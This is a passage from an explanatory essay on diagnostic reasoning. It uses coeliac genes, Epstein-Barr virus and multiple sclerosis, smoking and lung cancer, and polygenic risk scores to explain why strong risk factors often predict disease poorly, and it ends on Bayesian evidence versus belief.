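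Doctors mainly use the gene test when ruling out the disease would save trouble. *Celiac Disease*, a review of diagnostic standards, mentions people who have already given up gluten, those with an uncertain diagnosis, and relatives of patients. Genes don't change with diet, so the test still works for people who no longer eat gluten. The benefit for relatives is limited because only about a third test negative and can skip repeated testing. In the Australian community sample, 14 of the 48 women with a positive antibody test had none of the variants. Anderson and colleagues calculated that checking the genes of everyone with a positive antibody test could have avoided at least 40% of unnecessary gastroscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera into the gut to take a biopsy.

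### Epstein-Barr virus and multiple sclerosis

The Epstein-Barr virus can cause glandular fever, and it stays in the body for life. Researchers have long suspected it of causing multiple sclerosis (MS), in which inflammation damages the sheaths around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. This was difficult to test because about 95% of adults have the virus, MS is relatively rare, and symptoms begin about ten years after infection (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Epstein-Barr virus may be leading cause of multiple sclerosis*, 2022). A study has to start with many uninfected people and follow them for years.

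A team from the school, including Kjetil Bjornevik and Alberto Ascherio, found a suitable group in the US military. More than 10 million people served on active duty between 1993 and 2013. The military took their blood when they joined and every two years afterwards to screen for HIV, and it kept what was left over. The team identified 955 people who developed MS during their service, 801 of whom had adequate samples. Hrastelj and Robertson (2022) report in *A role for the Epstein–Barr virus in multiple sclerosis aetiology?* that the team tested each patient's earliest sample, the last one before MS began and one in between, and chose two similar people without MS for comparison.

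In the last sample before multiple sclerosis (MS) began, 800 of the 801 patients had antibodies to the Epstein-Barr virus, compared with 1,520 of the 1,566 controls (97%). The most informative people were the few who had not caught the virus when they joined. Among them, 34 of the 35 future patients had caught it by the last sample, compared with 61 of the 107 controls. The European Academy of Neurology's summary, *Epstein-Barr virus infection is a major risk factor*, gives the resulting hazard ratio as 32.4, meaning that people who caught the virus developed MS at about 32 times the rate of those who stayed uninfected.

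The team also checked two other explanations. Cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way, was no more common in future patients. It should have been if something about people's lives exposed them to both viruses and MS. A blood marker of nerve damage rose in future patients only after they had caught the Epstein-Barr virus, which is evidence against the disease starting first and making people more prone to infection.

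Horwitz, Hayes-Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Falling down the biological rabbit hole*, object that the strong association applies only to people infected during military service, and calculate an odds ratio of just 1.6 for those already infected when they joined. But they compare these people with everyone who was uninfected on joining, and 34 of the 35 patients in that second group caught the virus before they developed MS, so the group doesn't show the risk for people who stayed uninfected. Comparing people infected on joining with those who never caught the virus gives an odds ratio of about 24 from the paper's own counts. The objection therefore doesn't hold, though the size of the ratio is uncertain because it rests on a single uninfected patient. With two, it would have been about half as large.

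Multiple sclerosis (MS) probably does not develop without Epstein–Barr virus, but infection clearly isn't sufficient to cause it. *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis*, a review from 2026, puts the lifetime risk of MS at around 0.1% to 0.3%. At the higher figure, 3,000 of a million adults would get MS at some point, and about 2,996 of those 3,000 would be infected. Since 950,000 of the million adults would be infected, the lifetime risk among infected adults would be 0.32%. A positive test for the virus therefore raises a person's estimated lifetime risk from 0.30% to 0.32%.

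Every patient with a disease has its necessary cause, so the probability of disease given the cause is the base rate of the disease divided by the base rate of the cause. This is the highest value those base rates allow. If nearly everyone has the cause, it is almost the same as the base rate of the disease.

However, the low risk and the uninformative test have different explanations. An infected person's risk is low because the virus rarely leads to MS without other causes. The test is uninformative because almost everybody would test positive. Suppose that only 10% of adults had the virus, but that it was still necessary for MS and still led to it just as rarely. MS would then be much rarer, at about 0.03% of adults. A person who tested positive would have ten times the average risk, but that risk would still be only 0.3%.

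A negative test is more informative. In the example, only about 4 of the 50,000 uninfected adults would get MS, or 1 in 12,500. Rodomonti, Pache and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective In Silico Analysis of Routine Laboratory Data Supports a Specific Association*, found 492 people in a Berlin hospital's records who had a recorded diagnosis of MS and had taken an antibody test for the virus. Three had tested negative, but the researchers checked these patients' brain scans and spinal fluid and concluded that none of them had MS. All of the other 489 had the virus, compared with 91.9% of patients with ten other diseases.

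As in the Australian study, the researchers re-examined only the patients who lacked the marker. This would be circular if they had rejected the diagnoses because the marker was missing, but the researchers in both studies relied on other medical findings. Rechecking the 489 positive patients could not have lowered the 100% figure, because any who were found not to have MS would drop out of the calculation.

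The National MS Society's *More Evidence of Connection Between Epstein Barr* describes an earlier study with the same result in people recently diagnosed. The researchers suggested that if someone with MS-like symptoms has no sign of the Epstein-Barr virus, doctors should consider another diagnosis. A negative test can be very strong evidence, but it helps few patients because only about one adult in 20 has never had the virus. By comparison, about 44% of people lack the coeliac variants.

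### Smoking and lung cancer over different periods

Smoking gives a much higher posterior probability of disease than the other three markers, at least over a lifetime, but the probability over a few years is still low. *Association of smoking and polygenic risk with the incidence of lung cancer* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) followed 345,794 people without cancer in UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. Over a median of 7.2 years, 1,687 of them developed lung cancer.

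Of the 1,687 people in the study who developed lung cancer, 84.9% were current or former smokers. But only 1.15% of all current and former smokers in the study developed the disease. The figure was 2.1% among current smokers, 3.4% among people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years, and 0.11% among people who had never smoked. So about 98% of current smokers went seven years without a lung cancer diagnosis, even though smoking greatly raised the risk.

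*External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors* (2025) reports how many people developed lung cancer in a study of 30,404 adults in Guangzhou, China, of whom 5,826 had smoked and 24,578 had not.

| Follow-up | Smokers diagnosed | Never-smokers diagnosed | Share of patients who had smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71 (1.2%) | 74 (0.3%) | 49% |
| 10 years | 176 (3.0%) | 179 (0.7%) | 50% |
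| About 20 years | 327 (5.6%) | 392 (1.6%) | 45% |

When the period lengthened from 5 to 20 years, a smoker's chance of lung cancer rose more than fourfold, while the share of patients who had smoked hardly changed. Bayes' theorem explains the difference. A longer period makes the disease more common without making smoking more common, and it need not change the share of patients who smoked. A statement such as "half of lung cancer patients smoked" can therefore be true over every period, even though the risk it seems to describe varies severalfold.

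The Guangzhou figures also show how little we can learn about smokers' risk from only the share of patients who had smoked. About half of the patients there had smoked, compared with 85% in Britain. Yet 1.2% of the Guangzhou smokers developed lung cancer within five years, slightly more than the percentage of British smokers who developed it in about seven. The Guangzhou participants were older, and 19% of them had smoked, compared with 36% in Britain.

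For a lifetime figure, one has to allow for the possibility of dying from something else first. Bruder, Bulliard and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating lifetime and 10-year risk of lung cancer*, did this for two regions of Switzerland. They estimated that 6.7% of men and 4.1% of women would develop lung cancer at some point. To separate smokers from others, they used this formula for each year of age:

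never-smokers' risk = population risk / (share of never-smokers + share of current smokers × their relative risk + share of former smokers × their relative risk)

The relative risk is the risk in a group divided by the risk among never-smokers. Bruder and colleagues used 4.3 for former smokers and between 6.6 and 9.6 for current smokers, depending on age. In 2009–2013, 43% of Swiss men had never smoked, 32% smoked and 25% had stopped. Applying the formula once to the whole lifetime, with a relative risk of 9 for current smokers, gives a rough estimate of lifetime risk for men: about 1.5% for never-smokers and 14% for current smokers. For women, the rough estimates are about 1.2% and 10%.

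The probability that a smoker has lung cancer today, which is the one that matters for diagnosis, is much lower than the lifetime probability. Current smokers in the British study developed lung cancer at a rate of 3 per 1,000 per year. If a tumour is detectable for about a year before doctors would otherwise diagnose it, roughly 0.3% of these smokers have a detectable tumour at any given time. If it is detectable for two years, the figure is 0.6%. At the same yearly rate, about 3% would develop lung cancer within ten years, though this is probably an underestimate because the rate rises with age. A smoker's chance of lung cancer could therefore be given as 0.3%, 3% or 14%, depending on whether it refers to now, the next ten years or a lifetime.

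The remaining risk for someone with a genetic marker can also fall with age. Ankylosing spondylitis typically begins between 18 and 45, so a healthy 60-year-old with HLA-B27 has passed the years of greatest risk and is less likely to develop the disease than a newborn with the same gene.

The lifetime figures also let us compare smoking with the coeliac genes. About 57% of Swiss men were current or former smokers, almost the same as the 56% of Australians with a coeliac gene variant. On the rough calculation above, about 90% of men who get lung cancer have smoked, which is less than the 99.7% of people with coeliac disease who carry a variant. Yet about 11% of men who have ever smoked would get lung cancer, while only 2.3% of people with a variant have coeliac disease. The smoking figure is higher because lung cancer is about five times as common over a man's lifetime as coeliac disease is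 in the Australian population.

### Causes, risk factors and predictors

All four markers are risk factors, but calling one a cause means claiming that changing it would change the risk of disease. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 76% of the new lung cancers in their study would not have occurred if nobody had ever smoked. If the Epstein-Barr virus is a necessary cause of MS, preventing infection would prevent the disease. Ascherio expects that preventing infection would stop most cases.

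A predictor need not cause a disease to help tell who has it or will get it. The blood marker of nerve damage in the military study rose before patients had symptoms, probably because MS had already begun. The marker could help predict MS, but removing it from the blood would not protect anyone. HLA-B27 is useful to doctors even though, as Braun and Sieper explain, researchers have proved none of their several theories of how it contributes to disease.

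The Epstein-Barr virus is probably a cause of nearly every case of MS, but a positive test for it predicts almost nothing. Horwitz and colleagues accept that infection may be a precondition for MS, but they warn against rushing to a vaccine while so much about the other causes is unknown. Yet blocking a necessary cause would prevent the disease even if the other causes were not understood.

The posterior still matters for prevention, because it determines how many people must avoid a cause for one of them to avoid the disease. With a lifetime MS risk of 0.3%, a vaccine would have to prevent more than 300 infections to prevent one case. On the Swiss figures, if smoking explains the whole difference in risk, keeping about eight men from ever starting to smoke would prevent one case of lung cancer.

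## Why strong risk factors often predict poorly

Recruits who caught the Epstein-Barr virus developed multiple sclerosis at about 32 times the rate of those who stayed uninfected, yet a positive test for the virus hardly changes anyone's estimated risk. The ratio is even larger in the running example, where 90 of the 10,080 carriers (0.89%) have the disease, compared with 10 of the 89,920 non-carriers (0.011%). Dividing the first risk by the second gives a relative risk of about 80, but more than 99% of carriers don't have the disease.

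A relative risk is the ratio of two risks, so it doesn't show how large either one is. It also compares carriers with non-carriers, but people who don't know whether they carry the factor start from the population's average risk. If they learn that they carry it, their estimated risk rises 8.9-fold, from 0.1% to 0.89%. The rest of the 80-fold difference between carriers and non-carriers comes from the non-carriers' risk being one-ninth of the average.

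### What case-control studies can measure

Much of the evidence about risk factors comes from case-control studies. Researchers recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), and count how many in each group have the factor. This saves much work when a disease is rare. In the running example, researchers would need to examine about 100,000 randomly chosen volunteers to find 100 patients, but they could recruit that many patients from a few clinics.

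The drawback is that the researchers choose how many cases and controls to recruit, which sets the share of participants who have the disease. The table shows two case-control studies of the running example, one with 100 controls and one with 400.

| | 100 cases, 100 controls | 100 cases, 400 controls | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers with the disease | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Carriers without it | 10 | 40 | 9,990 |
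| Share of carriers who have the disease | 90% | 69% | 0.9% |
| Odds ratio | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Recruiting more controls lowers the share of carriers with the disease from 90% to 69%, and neither figure is close to the true posterior. Both studies do give the correct sensitivity (90%) and false positive rate (10%), because sensitivity is calculated only from the cases and the false positive rate only from the controls. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005) explain in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance* that researchers need either a study whose participants reflect the population or an outside estimate of how common the disease is to calculate predictive values. If that estimate is 0.1%, the likelihood ratio of 9 from either study gives a posterior of 0.89%.

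The odds ratio also stays the same however many controls the researchers recruit. It is the odds of having the factor among cases, here 90:10, divided by the odds among controls. Quadrupling the number of controls changes their odds from 10:90 to 40:360, which is the same ratio.

Dividing the odds of disease among carriers by the odds among non-carriers gives the same number. In the whole population, both calculations come to (90 × 89,910) / (10 × 9,990), or 81. Researchers can therefore work out how much the factor multiplies the odds of disease without knowing how common the disease is. For a rare disease, odds and risks are almost equal, so the odds ratio of 81 is close to the relative risk of 80. But the same odds ratio can occur at different base rates, so researchers cannot work out the base rate from it.

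### How common the factor is

In their work on screening, Khoury and colleagues also derived how predictive value depends on a factor's relative risk. Khoury and Wagener, in *Epidemiologic Evaluation of the Use of Genetics to Improve the Predictive Value*, give the formula for predictive value:

P(disease | factor) = d × R / [1 + e × (R − 1)]

Here d is the base rate of the disease, e is the base rate of the factor and R is the relative risk. If non-carriers have a risk of r, carriers have a risk of R × r. The base rate of the disease is the average of these two risks, weighted by each group's share of the population, so d = (1 − e) × r + e × R × r. Solving for r and multiplying by R gives the formula.

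Khoury and Wagener consider a disease that 1% of people get in their lifetime, and a factor that 10% of people have and that doubles the risk. People with the factor have a 1.8% risk according to the formula. The table extends the example to other relative risks and frequencies. Each cell gives the share of carriers who get the disease, followed in brackets by the share of patients who carry the factor.

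| Relative risk | Factor in 50% of people | Factor in 10% | Factor in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% (67%) | 1.8% (18%) | 2.0% (2%) |
| 10 | 1.8% (91%) | 5.3% (53%) | 9.2% (9%) |
| 100 | 2.0% (99%) | 9.2% (92%) | 50% (50%) |

If a disease affects 1% of people and half the population carry the factor, a carrier's risk can't exceed 2%, however large the relative risk is. If only 1% carry the factor, a carrier's risk can be much higher, but most patients lack the factor unless the relative risk is above about 100. Even at 100, about half of carriers don't have the disease and about half of patients aren't carriers. For rarer diseases, the relative risk must be larger. If the disease and the factor each affect 1 person in 1,000, the relative risk must be about 1,000 before half of carriers have the disease.

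Khoury and Wagener also describe a real gene variant that one study had linked to a sevenfold risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. About two thirds of the population may carry the variant, and preeclampsia occurs in at most 5% of pregnancies. With these numbers, the formula gives a risk of 7% for carriers and 1% for non-carriers, and about 93% of the women with preeclampsia would be carriers. A woman who learns that she carries the variant should therefore raise her estimate of her own risk only from 5% to 7%.

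### What an odds ratio of 3 means

Pepe and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers kept using odds ratios to judge markers meant for predicting disease in individuals. The odds ratio of a marker that is either present or absent depends on its sensitivity and its false positive rate:

OR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − false positive rate) / false positive rate]

Epidemiologists usually consider an odds ratio of 3 strong. Oestrogen replacement therapy taken without a second hormone to balance it has roughly this odds ratio for endometrial cancer. But Pepe and colleagues show that a marker with an odds ratio of 3 that is present in 10% of healthy people is present in only 25% of patients. A marker with the same odds ratio that is present in 80% of patients must also be present in almost 60% of healthy people. To be present in 80% of patients and only 10% of healthy people,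 a marker needs an odds ratio of (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9 / 0.1), or 36.

Useful markers need such high odds ratios because the odds ratio combines the evidence from positive and negative results, but each person gets only one result. The odds ratio equals the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by the likelihood ratio of a negative result. In the running example, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9, so the odds ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. For the marker with an odds ratio of 3 and a false positive rate of 10%, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

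Two markers with the same odds ratio can also differ in how well they predict. Pepe and colleagues describe a hypothetical screening test with an odds ratio of 507 in both men and women. It detects 97% of affected men and 94% of affected women, but wrongly flags 6% of healthy men and 3% of healthy women. In their example, 10% of each sex have the disease, so a positive result means a 64% chance of disease for a man and a 78% chance for a woman.

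A new marker can add little to prediction even when it is associated with the disease independently of the markers that doctors already use. Pepe and colleagues studied two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. CA-125 had a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.54 after they adjusted for CA-19-9. Yet at a false positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of the cancers and the best combination of the two detected 71%, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result rose only from 13.6 to 14.2. Researchers use significance tests to help decide whether an association is real, and a real association can still be too weak to change many people's results.

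### Markers measured on a scale

Blood pressure, cholesterol and many other risk factors are measured on a continuous scale. Patients and healthy people each have a range of values, often in the shape of a bell curve, and the two ranges overlap. Doctors can turn such a factor into a yes-or-no marker by choosing a cut-off and treating everyone above it as positive. Its sensitivity is then the share of patients above the cut-off, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy people above it.

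If the two curves have the same width, only the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations (a unit of spread), determines how well the marker can separate the groups. In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, Hingorani (2025) sets the cut-off so that 5% of healthy people are above it and asks what share of patients are above it. To detect 80% of patients, which Hingorani considers good, the centres must be 2.5 standard deviations apart. If they are 0.4 apart, the marker detects only 11%, compared with 5% for a useless marker, whose curves have the same centre.

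The likelihood ratio for a person with a particular value is the height of the patients' curve at that value divided by the height of the healthy people's curve. If the centres of the curves are s standard deviations apart, and the person's value is x standard deviations above the healthy average, the ratio is exp(s × x − s²/2). Each additional standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of disease by exp(s), which is about 1.5 when the centres are 0.4 apart and about 12 when they are 2.5 apart. An odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation can be highly statistically significant in a large study even though the two curves mostly overlap.

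Researchers often report larger odds ratios by comparing only people at the two ends of a risk factor's scale. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, give the example of a typical genetic score for coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of the scale gives an odds ratio of 3, and comparing the top and bottom tenths gives 5. Comparing the top and bottom hundredths gives 13 but leaves out 98% of the population. All three odds ratios describe the same score, which detects 12% of future patients at a 5% false positive rate.

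Hingorani and colleagues point out that blood pressure and LDL cholesterol are also poor predictors of coronary artery disease, although both help to cause it.

### Polygenic risk scores

The largest current dispute about weak predictors concerns polygenic risk scores. Geneticists have found thousands of common DNA variants that each slightly raise or lower the risk of a disease. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, giving more weight to those with stronger effects. A laboratory can calculate scores for many diseases from one blood or saliva sample, which can be taken at any age because a person's DNA doesn't change.

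Hingorani and colleagues converted the published results for 926 scores, covering 310 diseases, into detection rates. At a false positive rate of 5%, the median score detected 11% of the people who developed the disease, and the middle half of the scores detected between 8% and 18%. A high score therefore typically has a likelihood ratio of 11/5, or 2.2.

Applied to 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom will get the disease, such a score gives these results:

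| | Will get the disease | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 110 | 450 | 560 |
| Not high | 890 | 8,550 | 9,440 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A person with a high score has a 20% chance of getting the disease, double the average, and the score misses 89% of future patients. The posterior probability is lower for less common outcomes. About 5% of people aged 50 develop coronary artery disease within ten years, compared with about 11% of those with a high score. A 50-year-old woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer is about 2.4% on average and about 4.5% if she has a high score.

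Better scores have so far raised the detection rate only slightly. Hingorani compares two scores for coronary artery disease from the same research group. The odds ratio per standard deviation rose from 1.49 in 2018 to 1.73 in 2023. The group called this a significant improvement, but the detection rate rose only from 11% to 14%. Even doubling the distance between the curves from 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations would raise the detection rate only to about 20%, and the posterior in the table to about 31%.

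Polygenic scores also have a limit that more data can't remove, because much of a person's risk comes from things the scores cannot measure, as Sud, Horton and colleagues stress in *Realistic expectations are key to realising the benefits of polygenic scores*. The main exceptions are a few autoimmune diseases in which variants in the HLA region have large effects, as HLA-B27 does in ankylosing spondylitis.

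### Why most cases arise among people of average risk

Hingorani used the published performance of a breast cancer score from the company Genomics to work out how the cancers are distributed across the range of scores. The last column is each group's share of cancers divided by its share of women, which gives the group's risk relative to the average.

| Position on the score | Share of women | Share of breast cancers | Risk relative to average |
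|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Below the middle | 37% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 20% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Above the middle | 37% | 53% | 1.4 |
| Highest | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |

Women in the highest group have about ten times the risk of women in the lowest, but 90% of the cancers occur outside the highest group. The middle group alone has more cancers than the highest group because it contains almost seven times as many women.

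The number of cases at any score is the number of people with that score multiplied by their risk. For a typical score, people two standard deviations above the average have about 2.2 times the risk of people at the average, but there are only about 14% as many of them, so they account for about 30% as many cases. Future patients' scores form a bell curve centred just 0.4 standard deviations above the curve for healthy people, so about a third of healthy people score higher than the typical future patient.

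Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox. In *What Is the Best Strategy for Reducing Deaths from Heart Disease?*, Ebrahim uses the term for a consequence of it: a programme that reduces risk in the whole population requires everyone to take part, although relatively few will benefit. Treating only high-risk people gives each of them a better chance of benefiting, but it can't prevent cases among everyone else.

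### The case for using the scores

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on polygenic risk scores*, the geneticist Gilean McVean, who co-founded Genomics, objected that Hingorani and colleagues had judged the scores as if they were diagnostic tests. McVean argued that a score provides information about risk before screening or diagnosis, so that doctors can offer screening earlier or start preventive drugs in those at greatest risk. McVean added that nobody had evaluated existing risk calculators by the standard Hingorani and colleagues used.

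This objection is partly right. Calculated from the 2023 paper's figures, the predictive value of a conventional risk model is also low. In a modelled group of 100,000 people, the model used age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other ordinary risk factors to select 26,722 for cholesterol-lowering statins. Of these, 4,783 (18%) would have had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Hingorani calls a posterior of 20% "too low to be useful", yet doctors prescribe statins at similar probabilities. A low posterior alone therefore does not rule out polygenic scores, because whether to act on it also depends on the treatment.

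The conventional model, however, is better at finding future patients. At a false positive rate of 24%, it detects 60% of them, while the median polygenic score for coronary artery disease would detect about 41% on the bell-curve calculation. Few defenders of the scores propose using them alone, so the more important comparison is between the conventional model with and without a score.

**Combining scores with other risk factors.** Hingorani and colleagues re-analysed two studies that had added a polygenic score to a conventional model. In both studies, the researchers assumed that everyone with a ten-year risk above 10% would take a statin, and that statins would prevent a fifth of heart attacks and strokes.

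| | First study, without score | First study, with score | Second study, without score | Second study, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 186,451 | 186,451 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 61% | 81% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 23% | 42% | 41% |
| People given statins | 26,722 | 26,445 | 79,754 | 78,092 |
| Events prevented | 957 | 974 | 690 | 711 |

The scores prevented one more event for every 5,882 people tested in the first study and for every 8,879 in the second. Mark Iles, an epidemiologist at the University of Leeds, thought that the second study's gain of 3% "sounds reasonable". The scores also slightly reduced the number of people taking statins, by 277 in the first study and 1,662 in the second. James Ware, a cardiologist at Imperial College London, argued that a small gain might be worthwhile for people whose genetic data already exist,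 because calculating the score would then cost almost nothing. That seems right, but it is a much weaker argument for testing the whole population.

The gain is larger if doctors use the score only where it could change a decision. The first study estimated that calculating scores only for people with a conventional risk of 5% to 10% would prevent 1,029 events, 72 more than the conventional model alone. Hingorani re-analysed a British pilot study that instead added a score to QRISK, the calculator that British doctors use, for all 836 participants. Eligibility for statins didn't change for 90% of them, while 5% became eligible and 5% stopped being eligible. Hingorani emphasises that the total number eligible stayed the same, but the change could still be useful if those who became eligible were at higher risk than those who stopped being eligible. These counts don't show whether they were.

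In principle, combining a gene with another risk factor could improve prediction far more. In Khoury and Wagener's example, people with the factor had a 1.8% risk. If the factor harmed only people with a gene variant that 1% of the population carry, people with both would have a 91.8% risk. If the factor and the variant instead multiplied each other's effects, the risk for people with both would be 8%. Even in the first case, only 1 person in 1,000 would have both, and they would account for about 9% of patients.

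A stronger argument for the scores is that they could identify women who would benefit from mammograms before 50, the age at which routine screening starts in Britain. Hingorani and colleagues modelled offering mammograms to the 2,570 women with the highest scores among 100,000 women aged 40. About 4.2% of these women would develop breast cancer within ten years, compared with 2.4% of average women aged 50. If a 2.4% risk justifies screening at 50, a 4.2% risk would seem to justify it at 40.

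But these women would have only 108 of the 1,538 cancers in the group, and mammography would find 81 of those 108. Michael Inouye and Sam Lambert, who lead the catalogue of scores that the paper analysed, objected that in this model each woman is screened only once. They pointed to other studies that vary both the starting age and the interval between mammograms and find public health benefits at a reasonable cost.

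A larger model, by Huntley and colleagues, used yearly figures for British women in their forties. About 4 million women would need a genetic test to identify the fifth with the highest scores, who would have 2,811 of the 7,533 cancers. Screening that fifth would avert an estimated 102 deaths. Hingorani reports that Huntley and colleagues also found that starting screening for all women at 48 instead of 50 would avert about as many deaths without genetic testing. The score identifies women at higher risk, but so does their age, which doctors already know.

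Polygenic scores look more useful for prostate cancer. Laurence Hurst, an evolutionary geneticist who was otherwise sceptical, described a study of men who had seen their doctor about urinary symptoms. About 3.5% of such men develop prostate cancer within two years, but the figure was 8.8% in the fifth with the highest scores and below 1% in the fifth with the lowest. The highest fifth would therefore include about half of the cancers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the BARCODE1 trial*, which tested screening men with a polygenic score, Inouye later called the trial the strongest evidence so far that such a score is useful for prostate cancer screening.

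Ware noted that a polygenic score is available long before a person's blood pressure or cholesterol rises, so people at high risk could adopt healthier habits early. But younger people have a lower base rate of disease over any fixed period. A 40-year-old with a high score for coronary artery disease has a ten-year risk of about 4%, compared with 11% for a 50-year-old with a high score. Lifetime risks would be higher, but people would have to change their habits for decades. Babb de Villiers, Mills and Wilson (2026) report in *Polygenic scores and public health services* that telling people their risk does not reliably change how they live. Ware also warned that a low score could reassure people who still need to exercise and eat well.

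Supporters of polygenic scores often compare people with high scores to people who have a rare, powerful mutation. McVean argued that the scores can find many more people whose inherited risk is as high, but Hingorani disputes this for heart disease. People in the top 5% of a leading score have about three times the risk of everyone else, while carriers of mutations for familial hypercholesterolaemia, which causes very high cholesterol from birth, have about 15 times the usual risk up to the age of 50. The risks are similar only if the comparison is limited to carriers who have passed 60 without heart disease.

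A person's posterior probability also depends partly on which score the laboratory uses, because two scores can have the same sensitivity and false positive rate but flag largely different people. Abramowitz and colleagues calculated 46 scores for coronary artery disease in 170,000 Americans. The scores performed about equally well across the whole group, but the same person could be in the lowest 5% on one and the highest 5% on another.

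### Comparing scores with simpler alternatives

England's government plans to introduce polygenic scores as part of a new genomics service by 2035. In February 2026, Babb de Villiers and colleagues held a meeting about the scores with researchers, doctors, ethicists and health service commissioners, and concluded that the disagreement was not mainly about a lack of data. Public health specialists tend to ask whether testing would prevent more disease than offering treatment to everyone above a certain age. Doctors tend to ask whether a score would change what they should do for a patient whose risk is borderline. A score could be useful for that decision even if testing prevented no more disease than offering treatment by age.

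Other risk factors add little to age in predicting cardiovascular disease. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011), in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, simulated 500,000 people with the ages and risk factors of the population of England and Wales. Treating everyone aged 55 or over as positive detected 86% of first heart attacks and strokes, with a false positive rate of 24%. A standard calculator that also used blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes had a false positive rate of 21% at the same detection rate. These false positive rates are low partly because the simulation included children and young adults, who are almost all negative on either method. Among people aged 40 to 89, both rates were about twice as high.

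In the first of the two statin studies, giving statins to all 100,000 people would prevent 1,600 events, compared with 957 if only the people selected by the conventional model took them. But 73,278 more people would have to take statins, or 114 for each additional event prevented. Treating only the selected people would prevent one event for every 28 treated. Hingorani and colleagues think treating everyone is worthwhile because statins are cheap and safe. They accept that singling out people at very high risk may make sense when a treatment is expensive, scarce or harmful.

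## Evidence, belief and action after a positive marker

The argument over polygenic scores mixes three questions: how strongly a high score favours the hypothesis that someone will get the disease, how probable the disease is for that person, and whether a doctor should act. In 1997 the statistician Richard Royall proposed asking separately, for data of any kind, what evidence the data provide, what to believe, and what to do.

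The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a positive marker supports disease over no disease, and the posterior probability measures how strongly to believe that the person has the disease. The decision to treat depends on both the posterior probability and what the person stands to gain or lose from treatment.

### Strong evidence for an improbable hypothesis

Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play*, illustrate the difference with chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB). The X-ray is positive for 73.33% of people with TB and 2.85% of people without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.7. In a 1987 survey, 9.3 people per 100,000 had the disease. Of a million people, 93 would have TB, and about 68 of those would have a positive X-ray. So would about 28,500 of the others. A person with a positive X-ray therefore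 has a 0.24% chance of TB. (The paper prints this as 0.293%, but its own count of 239 genuine cases per 100,000 positive X-rays agrees with 0.24%.)

Statisticians who measure evidence by likelihood ratios often treat a ratio of 8 or more as fairly strong evidence, and 25.7 is well above that. Yet the person has only a 0.24% chance of having TB.

Evidence this strong is rare in people who don't have the disease. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 25.7 can occur in at most 1/25.7, or 3.9%, of them. But when almost nobody has the disease, nearly all positive results are false positives from this small group.

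The woman in the example went to her doctor with a persistent cough, so her probability of having TB before the X-ray was probably higher than 9.3 per 100,000. If 1% of such patients had TB, and the X-ray performed equally well among them, a positive result would raise her probability to 21%, although the evidence would be no stronger.

Shetty and colleagues also retell a story from the statistician Bradley Efron in which the evidence is much weaker. A friend expecting twin boys asked Efron how likely they were to be identical. About a third of twin pairs are identical, so the prior odds were 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time. A scan showing two boys is therefore twice as probable if the twins are identical, so the posterior odds were even. The scan was evidence that the twins were identical, but it gave the friend no reason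 to think they were more likely to be identical than fraternal.

### Answering the evidence question by mistake

Shetty and colleagues think this distinction explains why people so often overestimate the posterior. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to mental shortcuts that leave out the base rate. On the newer account, when people are asked how probable the disease is, they instead judge how strongly the result favours it, and they judge that correctly.

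The paper's example is a quiz about a group in which 0.24% of people have TB. A test detects everyone who has it and is wrongly positive for 2% of the others. (The paper prints 0.02%, which would make the correct answer 92%.) Someone who tests positive has about an 11% chance of having TB, so the closest option in the quiz is 10%. Shetty and colleagues report an average answer of 85%.

It is not clear how the account leads to 85%. The strength of the evidence in the quiz is a likelihood ratio of 50, not a percentage. If people took 50 to 1 as the odds of disease, they would answer 98%. But someone who ignored the base rate, and so treated TB and no TB as equally probable beforehand, would also answer 98%. The two explanations differ about why people leave out the base rate, and we can't tell from a single numerical answer which is right.

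Shetty and colleagues report no experiment on this, but researchers could test the account in two steps. The first is to tell each participant about one of the two markers compared earlier, which are present in 90% and 9% of patients but have the same likelihood ratio. Participants who answer the evidence question should give similar estimates whichever marker they are told about, while those who commit the inverse fallacy should answer 90% for the more common marker and 9% for the rarer one.

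An experiment would need different questions to separate the account from plain base-rate neglect. Some participants could first rate how strongly the result favours disease over no disease, then estimate the probability of disease. If people go wrong because they confuse the two questions, seeing both should lower their probability estimates. If they understand the question but don't know how to use a base rate, seeing both should make little difference.

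### The law of likelihood

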